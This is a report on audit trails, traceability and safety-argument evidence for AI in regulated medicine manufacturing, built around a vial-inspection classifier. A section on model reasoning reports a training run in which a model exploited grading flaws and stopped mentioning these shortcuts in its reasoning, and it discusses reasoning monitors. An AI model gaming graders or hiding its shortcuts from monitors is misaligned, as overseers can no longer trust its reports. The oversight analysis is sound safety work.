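# Audit trails, traceability and safety-argument diagrams as assurance evidence for AI in regulated sectors

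## What assurance evidence is and which rules apply

Assurance evidence is the recorded information that makes a company confident a system is fit and safe for a stated use. Makers of medicines and medical devices need this evidence for computer systems whose errors could affect a patient, and they must be able to show it to independent inspectors. Much of it comes from software tools, which export logs of who approved what, tables that link requirements to tests, and diagrams of the safety argument. When the system contains an AI model, a reviewer has to decide whether such an output supports the claim that the model is safe for its use.

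On a filling line for an injectable medicine, for example, a camera photographs each filled and sealed vial, and an image classifier sorts it into "accept" or "reject". The manufacturer trained the classifier on labelled photographs and then froze its parameters. The classifier replaces human inspectors, who looked for glass particles, cracks and badly seated stoppers. A wrong "reject" wastes a good vial, but a wrong "accept" can put glass into a patient's bloodstream. Suppose a test report states that the classifier rejected every defective vial in the test set. Before anyone relies on that report, it must be authentic, relevant to the claim it is meant to support, and strong enough to support it.

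A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as. For a test result, this means that someone ran the test on the stated model and date, and that any later change to the result left a trace. An audit trail usually provides the technical support for authenticity. It is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record from which a reviewer can reconstruct how other records were created, changed and deleted. Inspectors also use the ALCOA+ criteria to judge whether records are trustworthy. Records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and also complete, consistent, enduring and available.

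An authentic report can still be irrelevant, for example if the manufacturer tested last year's version of the classifier, or tested it on clear glass when the line now fills amber vials. Relevance depends on the intended use, meaning the documented task, inputs and limits for which the company has to show that the system is fit. It also depends on traceability, the recorded links from each hazard or requirement to the design, test and result that address it. If no link runs from the hazard "glass particle in vial" to a test with glass particles, an accurate report may still be irrelevant to that hazard.

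Strength is how large a claim the evidence can support. Suppose the test set held 60 vials with glass particles and the classifier caught all 60. A classifier that misses one such vial in 20 would still pass that test about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate that no manufacturer would tolerate. This is one reason companies set an acceptance criterion, a performance threshold that they fix and approve before the test.

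Software can help a great deal with the authenticity of evidence and a fair amount with its relevance, since it can store links and flag missing ones. It can help much less with strength, because a document system preserves a badly designed test just as well as a good one.

### The vocabulary and the tools

In this field, assurance means justified confidence that a system is fit and safe for a stated use. Objective evidence is recorded information that another person can check and that bears on whether the system meets a requirement. Validation is documented proof that a system does what its intended use requires. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean adjusting a model against data held back from training. "Tuning" is a safer name for that step, because it does not validate the model in the regulatory sense.

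GxP is the collective name for the good-practice rules for making, testing and studying medicines. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of those rules that governs the vial line. The regulated company is the firm that answers to the regulator for a system, regardless of who built or hosts it.

Companies can also explain how their evidence supports their claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any property. A safety-argument diagram shows the case's claims, the reasoning between them and the evidence beneath, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the vial report, one defeater would be that the test photographs came from a laboratory bench,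 not from the line.

Four kinds of tool produce most of the outputs at issue.

| Kind of tool | Typical output | Output for the vial classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic quality and document management | Signed documents, deviation and change records, audit trails | The approved test plan; the record of a change of lamp above the camera |
| Requirements and test management | Traceability tables, test reports | A row that runs from "glass particle" to a requirement, a test and a result |
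| Model and data registries | Version identifiers, file fingerprints, lists of datasets, performance figures | The identity of the frozen model and of the photographs that tested it |
| Argument editors | Safety-argument diagrams | A top claim about safe inspection of this vial on this line, with the test report at the bottom |

### United States: a records law and a guidance on software

Whether a company must have these outputs, and what an inspector may demand of them, depends on texts with different legal force. Some are laws, and others are guidance in which a regulator explains how a company can meet the law. Several of the texts that matter most for AI are still drafts, which are not binding and may change.

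In the United States, the main text on electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11, a binding federal regulation from 1997. It sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. It applies across the products the agency regulates, including drugs and devices, wherever another FDA rule requires a company to keep the record. Part 11 contains nothing specific to AI. Its requirements mainly concern whether records are authentic, so a company could comply fully even if the test it recorded was useless.

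Guidance on fitness for use came much later, when FDA issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from the previous September. It covers computers and automated data processing systems, including AI and machine-learning tools, that device manufacturers use in production or in their quality management system. Its recommendations are non-binding, but 21 CFR Part 820 requires manufacturers to validate such software for its intended use. The revised Part 820, which incorporates the international quality standard ISO 13485, took effect the day before the guidance came out.

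FDA defines computer software assurance as a risk-based way to establish and maintain confidence that software is fit for its intended use. The manufacturer considers how a software failure would affect the device's safety or quality, then does as much assurance work as that risk requires and no more. FDA counts software that automates inspection as used directly in production, and development tools that test or monitor other software as supporting production. It treats both as part of production or the quality system, so a company that uses a test-management tool has to consider assurance for that tool too.

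This guidance gives no recommendations for software that is itself a medical device or part of one, such as a program that reads X-rays. It also does not cover the vial classifier, because a vial of medicine is a drug. The binding American rules for that classifier are in 21 CFR Part 211, which covers the manufacture of finished drugs. The guidance would apply if the same camera and classifier inspected components for an infusion pump.

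### European Union: the GMP guide and its drafts

European law on making medicines is set out in directives, and a guide, EudraLex Volume 4, explains how to interpret them. The European Commission lists Directive (EU) 2017/1572 among the directives behind good manufacturing practice (GMP) for human medicines. The guide is made up of chapters and annexes. The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), which covers documentation, says at the start that it provides guidance for interpreting the GMP principles in the legislation. However, inspectors use the guide to interpret the law, and a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to explain why.

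Annex 11 is the most relevant part of the guide here. It covers computerised systems in all GMP-regulated work, including the camera, database and control software around the vial classifier. The version in force dates from 2011 and has no provisions specific to machine learning. Until a new annex takes effect, an inspector examining the classifier has to work from Annex 11's general expectations and the guide's annex on qualification and validation.

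European inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU, have jointly drafted a revision of *Annex 11* to reflect changes in technology and regulation and to remove ambiguities. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the draft strengthens controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and security, and tightens the oversight of suppliers. The consultation also covered a revised Chapter 4, under which documents in image, video or audio form must stay complete and readable throughout their life. That would include the few hundred thousand photographs of vials that a company might keep as raw evidence.

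The third draft in the package, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is new. It would supplement Annex 11 where a manufacturer of medicines or active substances uses an AI model in a critical application, meaning one with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial classifier fits this description almost exactly, and the draft uses "accept" and "reject" as its example of a classification. Under the draft, the regulated company should hold and review the documentation even when a supplier trained and tested the model. The model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the vial manufacturer would need to know how many defects its human inspectors miss.

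The draft covers only models that are both static, meaning that they do not change their performance in use by taking in new data, and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs give identical outputs. The frozen classifier meets both conditions. It could still give different verdicts on two photographs of the same vial, because the image files are never identical and a slight shift in reflection could turn an "accept" into a "reject".

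Annex 22 is still a draft, and its expected publication has been delayed. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026, according to its notes of a February meeting with industry. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending the final texts of Chapter 4, Annex 11 and Annex 22 to the Commission. By mid-June the expected publication date had moved to early 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (EMA, 2026) of a data steering group. On 4 November 2026, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording may change, in the Pharmaceutical Online column *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

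### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that applies across sectors. It entered into force in August 2024, but its heaviest obligations, those for "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in its Annex I. Many older summaries still give the earlier dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

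Medical devices are among the Annex I products. An AI system that is a device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device law requires an outside body to assess the product. A system on the market before the 2028 date is exempt from the new obligations unless its design changes significantly. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to relax parts of the Act.

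The vial classifier is a harder case. Medicines legislation is not on the Annex I list and inspecting vials is not an Annex III use, so the classifier is not high-risk on either of those grounds. It could still be high-risk under machinery law, since the inspection station is a machine. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into a separate part of Annex I, so the corresponding AI requirements will apply to machine builders through the machinery regulation, by August 2028, instead of directly through the Act.

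It is unclear whether the classifier would count as a safety component of that machine. The European Union's definition now excludes AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of quality control, but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Vial inspection is quality control, and its failure can hurt someone. The text does not specify whether the dangers covered by machinery law include harm to a patient months later through a medicine. High-risk status would also depend on whether the machine needs third-party assessment. A manufacturer that concludes its classifier is outside the high-risk category should record why.

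### The dispute over generative AI in Annex 22

The most contested sentence in draft Annex 22 concerns generative AI and large language models. PIC/S excluded them from the annex and added that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The same applies to models that keep learning in use and models with probabilistic output. Generative AI may still help with non-critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that its output suits the intended use.

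Industry associations objected and, at the February 2026 meeting, asked for room to use generative AI even in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supports it. According to EMA, regulators replied that they had no current position on the points raised. By the summer, the agency had gone further. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's notice of a two-day workshop on Annex 22, reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially enabling such technologies, and describes the search for control measures as part of a proposed risk-based approach. Experts presented in open session on 30 June, and the drafting group was to review their contributions in closed session on 1 July.

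The argument for exclusion is about whether test evidence remains valid over time. A company validates a system, places it under change control, and continues to rely on the original evidence because the system in use is still the one it tested. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in the trade press, Drapeau (2026) grants that manufacturers already control many variable processes, including biological assays, so random output is only part of the problem. Drapeau attributes the difficulty to four of the draft's own controls, which depend on things that the user of a language model bought from a supplier may not have.

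A company without access to a language model's training data cannot show that its test cases were absent from that data, so a good score may reflect memory instead of skill. When asked why it gave an answer, the model generates more text, which may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Confidence scores are also a problem, because the probability of a word does not measure whether the statement is true. A vendor that hosts the model may also change it on its own schedule, and the company's evidence would then describe a system that no longer exists.

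These objections are serious, but they only partly match the draft's boundary. A company could come close to satisfying both "static" and "deterministic" by running a frozen language model on its own servers, with settings that always pick the most likely next fragment. That would prevent silent updates by the vendor, but the training data would still be unknown and the confidence scores still misleading. An ordinary image classifier has the same independence problem if its vendor discloses little about the training photographs, as the draft acknowledges in principle. Determinism looks like the wrong place to draw the line. It matters more whether the company can obtain relevant and sufficiently strong evidence about the model, which a log of the model's outputs cannot supply, even if the log is authentic.

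Drapeau proposes qualifying a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, against criteria fixed in advance, instead of asking whether the model can be validated. GMP has always dealt with human variability in roughly this way. The draft leaves room for this approach because it lets a company test a model less where a human operator makes the decision, provided the company monitors the operator's training and consistency.

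A reviewer can check every output of an AI tool and still miss an error that is visible only across outputs. Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online describes a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations by risk and whose quality team approved each classification. Each one looked reasonable, but when the reviewers compared results by site, they noticed that one packaging site never received a "high". The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and scored events low when they lacked words such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account of one client, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is a reason to doubt any rule that accepts human review in place of testing.

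The workshop questions suggest that the regulators are aware of the problem. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails (technical checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs) can limit fabricated data, and what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on them. It also asked what happens when the guardrails run on infrastructure outside the manufacturer's control, and whether no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions.

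Even with a softer exclusion, it would be hard to separate critical from non-critical work. A language model that drafts the test report for the vial classifier never decides whether to accept or reject a vial. But if it invents a figure and nobody notices, the error enters the record that the manufacturer relies on to replace its inspectors, and data integrity is one of the three things that make an application critical under the draft.

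## Audit trails and the logs of AI systems

Companies usually rely on audit trails to guard against invented or altered figures in their records. Regulators wrote the rules for audit trails with human users in mind. The rules suit the settings around the vial classifier, which people change, but they fit less well with the classifier's results or the work of AI agents. In these agents, a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software.

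### What makes an audit trail acceptable

The American requirement is in paragraph (e) of *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR. Companies must use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. Later changes must not hide earlier information. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let FDA review and copy it.

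The European Commission's 2011 text of Annex 11 is looser, requiring manufacturers only to consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. The draft revision from PIC/S and the European inspectors makes an audit trail a firm expectation and increases the number of clauses on the subject from one to ten.

| Feature | 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Annex 11 (2011) | Draft Annex 11 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
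| When a company needs a trail | When operators create, change or delete electronic records | When a risk assessment supports it | When users can change data, settings or access rights, acknowledge alarms or sign |
| Who | "Operator" actions, with no list of fields | Identity of the operator | User, and role if the user has several |
| What | Earlier information stays visible | GMP-relevant changes and deletions | The item, its old value and its new value |
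| When | Date and time | Date and time | Date, time and any time zone, at the moment of the event |
| Why | No requirement | A documented reason | A reason that the software prompts for whenever a value changes |
| Protection | "Secure" | General access controls | Always on, and no user can edit it |
| Review | Open to the agency | Regular | Targeted, by a peer, normally before batch release |

If the software allows anyone to switch off the trail, change its settings or change the system clock, the draft restricts that power to administrators who do no GMP work and requires each use of it to create an entry. The clock matters because a person who sets it back an hour can produce a false time stamp that looks genuine. In slides on the rules for safety-testing laboratories, Lægemiddelstyrelsen (2024), the Danish medicines agency, adds that the trail should also record automatically when someone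 switches it on again, which lets a reviewer see how long the gap lasted.

Industry has objected to several of these clauses. In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) argued that the reason for a change is not always worth recording. For example, staff continually update a drug-safety database as new information comes in, and the process itself explains each update. ISPE proposed an exception for cases where the reason is clear from context. This seems sensible for a drug-safety database, but it would be a poor rule for the classifier's settings, because the engineer who changes one will nearly always think the reason is clear.

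ISPE also wanted to delete the clause on independent reviewers. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025), a consultancy's comparison, lists the clause as an addition to the 2011 text. ISPE pointed out that quality staff and laboratory supervisors closely involved in testing and release often and rightly do these reviews. It feared that companies would hand the job to the IT department. The draft partly addresses this concern by describing the independent review as a peer review, so a second engineer could check the first one's changes. An IT specialist would be independent too, but might not know whether a lower threshold rejects more vials or fewer.

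### One entry in full

Suppose the classifier gives each vial a defect score between 0 and 1 and rejects any whose score reaches the rejection threshold. One morning a process engineer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 to reject more vials. Under the draft, the entry would look roughly like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | User "hlindqvist", role: process engineer |
| What | Rejection threshold, vial classifier, line 4 |
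| Old value | 0.80 |
| New value | 0.70 |
| When | 14 October 2026, 06:42:17, UTC+2 |
| Why | Two vials with glass particles scored 0.74 and 0.77 in the weekly challenge test; change request 311 |

The engineer typed the new value and the reason, and the software recorded the rest at that moment. The draft prohibits recording such data at the end of a process. An engineer who wrote up the shift's changes from memory at two in the afternoon could easily get the order wrong, and the order determines which vials passed under which threshold. With the time stamp, a reviewer can separate the vials inspected before 06:42 from those inspected after. If the software had overwritten 0.80 with 0.70 and added a date, the record would also break the American rule, because the old value would be lost.

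In a challenge test, staff run vials with known defects through the machine. Both vials in the entry scored below 0.80, so the old threshold accepted them. A reviewer should therefore want to know how many vials with glass left the plant before that morning. The entry also doesn't show that 0.70 is the right value. Two vials are weak evidence for any threshold, and under the draft, a company should requalify and revalidate a system after a significant change.

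If the audit trail is sound, an entry establishes what was changed, when, from which account and for what stated reason. It identifies the person who made the change only if users keep their passwords to themselves. The draft treats any shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity.

ISPE's preferred wording might exclude this entry from the audit trail, because ISPE wants to reserve the term for the history of particular GMP records and to move settings, access rights and alarms into separate logs. This has some support, since Part 11 ties each trail to a record, and EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) separately defines an event log as an automated log of things like system access and alerts. But the threshold helps to determine every verdict the classifier gives. Reconstructing a verdict requires the history of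 that setting, so the company should protect that history as carefully as the verdicts and keep it for as long.

### Reviewing the trail

A busy production line can generate thousands of entries per batch, and the draft accepts that reading them all may not be effective. Reviewers should look for changes that suggest a breach of GMP, and especially check the reasons given for them. Users must be able to sort and search the entries, or export them to a tool that can, so a flat, locked file or a long printout is not acceptable. The review should come before batch release unless the company can justify the risk of finding a problem later. If a review is directly relevant to release, its results must be available to the Qualified Person, the named expert who certifies each batch in the EU.

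Repetition is one of the warning signs in the draft. On the vial line, an operator might send a tray of rejected vials past the camera again, and a borderline vial may pass on a later attempt because a new photograph can change the verdict. If it has a 30% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A reviewer who sorts the log by tray number would notice the repeats, but one who reads it chronologically could miss them because no single verdict would look odd.

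Under the draft, systems should also keep two related logs. An alarm log records each alarm, who acknowledged it and any comment on why, and users who do GMP work cannot edit it or switch it off. An access log records every login and logout, and can also help show who could open the test photographs before a test.

### Making tampering visible

These controls work inside the application, but someone may be able to reach the database underneath it. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, describes a common design in which the application only adds rows to a table. A database administrator, or a thief with the administrator's password, can still change or delete a row directly without the application detecting it. The company usually wouldn't know either, and Buta warns that telling an inspector so can lead to a Form 483, the list of observations that FDA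 leaves after an inspection.

The usual remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and in practice any change gives a different one. Buta suggests SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Each entry stores a hash that the software computes from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version with small numbers is enough to show how this works. Let each entry be a number *e*, start from a hash of 1, and compute each new hash *h* as the remainder on dividing by 97:

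*h*(new) = (7 × *h*(previous) + *e*) mod 97

| Entry | Number *e* | Stored hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lamp replaced | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 2: threshold changed | 45 | 81 | 82 |
| 3: batch started | 30 | 15 | 22 |

If someone changes the number in entry 2 to 46 but leaves the stored hashes alone, a checking program computes a hash of 82 for that entry, finds 81 in the log, and reports a break. If the forger then replaces 81 with 82, entry 2 passes, but the program computes 22 for entry 3 and finds 15. Each repair moves the break to the next entry, until the forger has replaced the last hash and the whole log is consistent again.

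A forger who controls the whole log can alter entries and recompute the hashes with a few lines of code, since the hash function is public and needs no secret key. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. A chain on its own therefore doesn't support Buta's claim that a hash chain lets a company prove mathematically that nobody has modified the log.

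To detect the forgery, the company needs a copy of the latest hash in a place that the forger cannot reach. If the quality department had noted the number 15 in its own files that day, the forger's 22 would not match it. Buta's article describes stronger versions, in which the company signs the latest hash every day with a key that it keeps offline, or lodges the hash with an outside time-stamping service. Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, one hash a day is enough for a log of any length. A forger could still alter entries made since the last copy, and the chain will preserve any value that was false when it was entered.

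Buta lists some practical mistakes in building a hash chain. Two servers that write at the same moment can both build on the same previous hash and corrupt the chain, so each has to lock the end of the chain while it writes. The software must also convert an entry to bytes the same way every time, or an unchanged entry may fail the check because of a stray space or a different date format. Older entries have no hashes, and computing them now would prove nothing about what happened to those entries before. Buta advises documenting the date on which the chain begins instead.

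Buta acknowledges that Part 11 does not require hash chains. The draft's clauses on audit trails don't require them either, but the draft does suggest hashes for paper signatures on electronic records. A company can print the record's hash on the signature page, so that a later change to the record invalidates the signature.

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow, because a program has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, is faster to check. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million entries take 20 rounds. To prove that one vial's verdict is in the log, the company gives the inspector the entry and the neighbouring hash from each of the 20 levels. The inspector combines them one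 by one and compares the result with the root.

With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. This is a large saving, since a line running at 300 vials a minute would produce a million verdicts in under two and a half days. Someone other than the log's administrator still has to hold a copy of the root. The proof shows only that an entry is in the log, so it cannot reveal a verdict that the software never recorded.

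### The model's own actions

Under clause 12.1 of the draft, the audit trail "automatically logs all manual user interactions". This wording clearly covers the engineer's change to the threshold, but it doesn't cover actions that aren't manual, such as the classifier rejecting a vial or an agent opening a deviation record, editing a field and closing the record.

Part 11 has a similar problem with the word "operator". According to *Understanding audit trail requirements in electronic GxP systems*, an article by the software vendor Montrium, FDA explained when it issued the final rule that an audit trail should generally cover operator actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". An agent's edit to a batch record is surely important enough, but it is unclear whether the agent counts as an operator.

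Despite this gap, a manufacturer would be unwise to log nothing, because the draft's general principles still call for attributable and trustworthy data, whoever or whatever produced it. For classification models, draft Annex 22 also calls for the system to log a confidence score for each outcome during testing, where applicable.

The more immediate danger is misattribution. If an AI agent makes 400 edits overnight through an engineer's login, the audit trail will look in order but attribute the edits to the engineer. Each agent should have its own account, and the log should also identify the person who set it to work.

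Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both periods can be longer if the purpose of the system or another law requires it.

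Even when these postponed duties start to apply, they will not replace an audit trail. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Article 12 does not require logs to record the old value, the new value or the reason for a change, and it does not specify any protection against tampering.

The Act's six-month minimum is also very short for medicines. EU manufacturers must keep batch documents until one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is later. If a nurse found glass in a vial eighteen months after filling, a company that had kept its logs for only six months would no longer have the ones from that filling.

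ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, could supply some of the missing detail. In 2025 it was still a draft for comment. It describes common logging capabilities and an information model for events, which would give companies a shared vocabulary for what to record. Companies that follow it would be legally presumed to comply with the Act only if the European Commission listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

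Research on agents is at an earlier stage. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents. They argue that companies should validate an agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps it takes and how each one depends on the last, and they put "audit-ready evidence structures" on their research agenda. Of the 262 papers, 105 concern how agents behave and only 14 concern whether a validation stays valid over time. These counts measure the quantity of research, not its quality, and a single reviewer screened the papers. Still, a company designing a log for an agent today has little published work to help it show that last year's evidence still applies, which is what GMP inspectors care about most.

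### What a reconstruction needs

A log should let someone work out later what happened and check it. For an AI system, this requires at least six things.

| Item | Vial classifier | Agent that drafts batch reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Fingerprint of the model file; threshold and camera settings | The vendor's model identifier and settings; full text of the instructions |
| Input | The original photograph | The request and every document the agent read |
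| Tool calls | The command to the reject gate | Each query or command, and the reply |
| Output | Accept or reject | The draft, and any record the agent changed |
| Confidence | The defect score | Often nothing meaningful |
| Human decision | Any override, and who made it | What the reviewer changed, approved or refused |

Companies are most likely to leave tool calls out of the log. Suppose an agent has to report how many vials the classifier rejected in batch 118. It queries the database for batch 181 by mistake, receives the answer 12, and writes "12 rejected vials" in its report. The true figure was 47. From the request and the final report alone, an investigator could not tell whether the agent invented the number, misread it or queried the wrong batch. A record of the query would show that it queried the wrong batch, which matters because the company would respond differently to each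 error.

With a complete log for the classifier, an investigator can run a much stronger check by loading the same frozen model, feeding it the stored photograph and seeing whether it gives the same score. This works only if the company kept the photograph itself, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but cannot recreate a deleted file. For a language model on a vendor's servers, the old version may no longer be available, and the company must rely on the vendor to say which version was running.

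Draft Annex 22 calls for records of human review when that review makes up for lighter testing of the model, and the review may have to cover every output, as the Pharmaceutical Online column explains. The draft also suggests that a system could flag low-confidence results as "undecided". On the vial line, a person would then look at those vials. If the log holds the confidence score, the person's verdict and the time of both, the company can check whether the person properly examined the vials, for example by looking for an inspector who cleared 500 undecided vials in ten minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds each.

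### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be logged. It is weaker evidence than the reason an engineer gives in an audit trail, because it is more output from the model whose behaviour is in doubt. An engineer's stated reason can also be false, but the company can question the engineer, hold the engineer responsible, and look up the challenge test that the entry cites.

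Google has published evidence of how far a model's written reasoning can drift from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In one training run, a penalty for getting a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, instead of doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

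Cheng (2026) quotes the report's results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while mentions of them in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning text caused the drop.

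If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, while the number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the log would have thought the behaviour had improved slightly, when it had got worse.

This was a small run with a known fault, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the percentages don't carry over to other systems. But a manufacturer that buys a language model cannot know what pressures the vendor's training put on the reasoning text. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presents a UK AI Security Institute report, drawing on 25 expert interviews, about whether oversight will weaken as models improve.

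The reasoning text is still worth keeping. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that having a second model read the reasoning of a model working on coding tasks could be far more effective at catching shortcuts than watching only the model's actions and outputs. If an agent's log contains a plan to make up a missing figure, someone should investigate immediately, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

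A better way to find out why a model acted is to change something and run it again. Researchers at Anthropic treat reasoning transcripts cautiously because they may not be faithful, and also compare a model's behaviour across similar runs and runs with altered conditions. A manufacturer could have tested the deviation tool that relied on words such as "sterile" in the same way, by adding "sterile" to a packaging report, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the risk rating went up. It would have needed the exact model version, instructions and input from the log.

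## Traceability and test reports

A company can test a model by adding the word "sterile" to a packaging report and rerunning the model. The test becomes useful evidence when the company can show which requirement it addresses, which version of the model was tested, and what result would have counted as a failure. Trace links and the test report should contain this information.

### From hazard to result

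For conventional software, a traceability chain has five items. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and a requirement states in testable terms what the system must do about it. The design describes how the system does it, a test checks whether it does, and the result records what happened. A trained model's behaviour also depends on the data used to train it, so the chain for the vial classifier needs three more items: the training data, the model version and the test data version.

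| Item | Entry for one hazard on the vial line |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-03: a glass particle reaches a patient's bloodstream |
| Requirement | R-12: reject at least 99% of vials that contain a glass particle of 0.2 mm or more |
| Design | D-08: side lighting, two photographs per vial, rejection threshold 0.70 |
| Training data | Photograph set 5 |
| Model | Version 3.2, with the fingerprint of its file |
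| Test data | Test set 4, with 299 glass-particle vials that the developers never used |
| Test | T-31: run each vial past the camera once and count the misses |
| Result | No misses, 20 October 2026 |

A reviewer can follow the chain down from a hazard to see whether anyone tested for it, or up from a test to see why the test exists. The version numbers matter as much as the links. After the process engineer lowered the rejection threshold on 14 October, every earlier test result applied to a version of the system that the line no longer used.

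Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, the company should evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects that the model examines, and decide whether to retest, fully justifying any decision not to. If the model inspects glass vials, a new vial supplier would be such a change, even if the software is unchanged. A trace tool can list the tests that the change might affect, but someone who knows the process has to decide which ones to repeat.

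The link to training data can expose a gap before any test does. The training data for the deviation tool in the Pharmaceutical Online column included nothing from the packaging site. A trace entry listing the sites in the training set would have made the omission easy to spot. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data.

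Clause 6.5 of PIC/S's draft Annex 11 calls for documented traceability between individual requirements, design specifications and test cases, and encourages companies to use tools for it. Under clause 9.5, a test case that doesn't refer to a requirement or specification does not meet the requirements for qualification and validation, however well it is designed and run. According to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 by April 2026 but had not yet reviewed them in detail.

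### What link coverage measures

Link coverage is the share of requirements that have a link of a given kind. Suppose the manufacturer wrote 40 requirements for the vial classifier. Of these, 38 have at least one test and 36 have at least one passing test.

Test coverage = 38 ÷ 40 = 95%

Pass coverage = 36 ÷ 40 = 90%

So two requirements have no test, and two others have tests but have not passed them. Whether the company can start using the classifier depends on which four they are. Draft Annex 11 permits conditional approval when a system misses some acceptance criteria, provided a documented assessment shows that the shortfall will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The validation report must state that the approval is conditional, and the company must follow up the open items. Conditional approval might be acceptable if the four requirements concern the layout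 of a monthly summary, but not if one of them is R-12, which concerns glass in vials. The percentages do not show this difference because they count every requirement equally.

Coverage also depends on which requirements the company lists. If it deletes the two untested ones, test coverage rises to 100% without any new testing. If nobody wrote a requirement for amber vials, the matrix shows no gap for them, because it only covers written requirements. The reviewer therefore needs to compare the requirements with the hazards and the intended use before looking at the percentages.

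A matrix can be full and still contain irrelevant tests. Suppose R-12 links to a test in which an operator loads a stored photograph of a defective vial and checks that the screen displays "reject". The test passes and the cell turns green. But the test mainly checked the display, and it used only one photograph, which may have come from the training set. It gives almost no evidence about whether the classifier finds 99% of glass particles on a moving line.

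One way to check a trace link is to ask whether the linked test would fail if the system did not meet the requirement. The manufacturer can try this on a test bench by replacing the classifier with a dummy program that accepts every vial, then running all the tests again. Any test that still passes is not evidence that the system detects defects. Researchers have run controlled experiments on whether trace links help the engineers who use them, but even a helpful link can lead to a weak test.

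### What belongs in the report

Draft Annex 22 and the FDA guidance on computer software assurance both describe what a company should record about a test. The FDA guidance applies only to device makers but covers all kinds of production software, and it is less specific about data than the European draft.

| Item | Draft Annex 22 | FDA's "appropriate record" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Full description of the task and of common and rare inputs, approved before testing | Statement of the intended use |
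| Risk | Effort in proportion to risk | Result of the risk-based analysis |
| Pass mark | Metrics and acceptance criteria, approved before testing | Expected results in the plan, for scripted tests |
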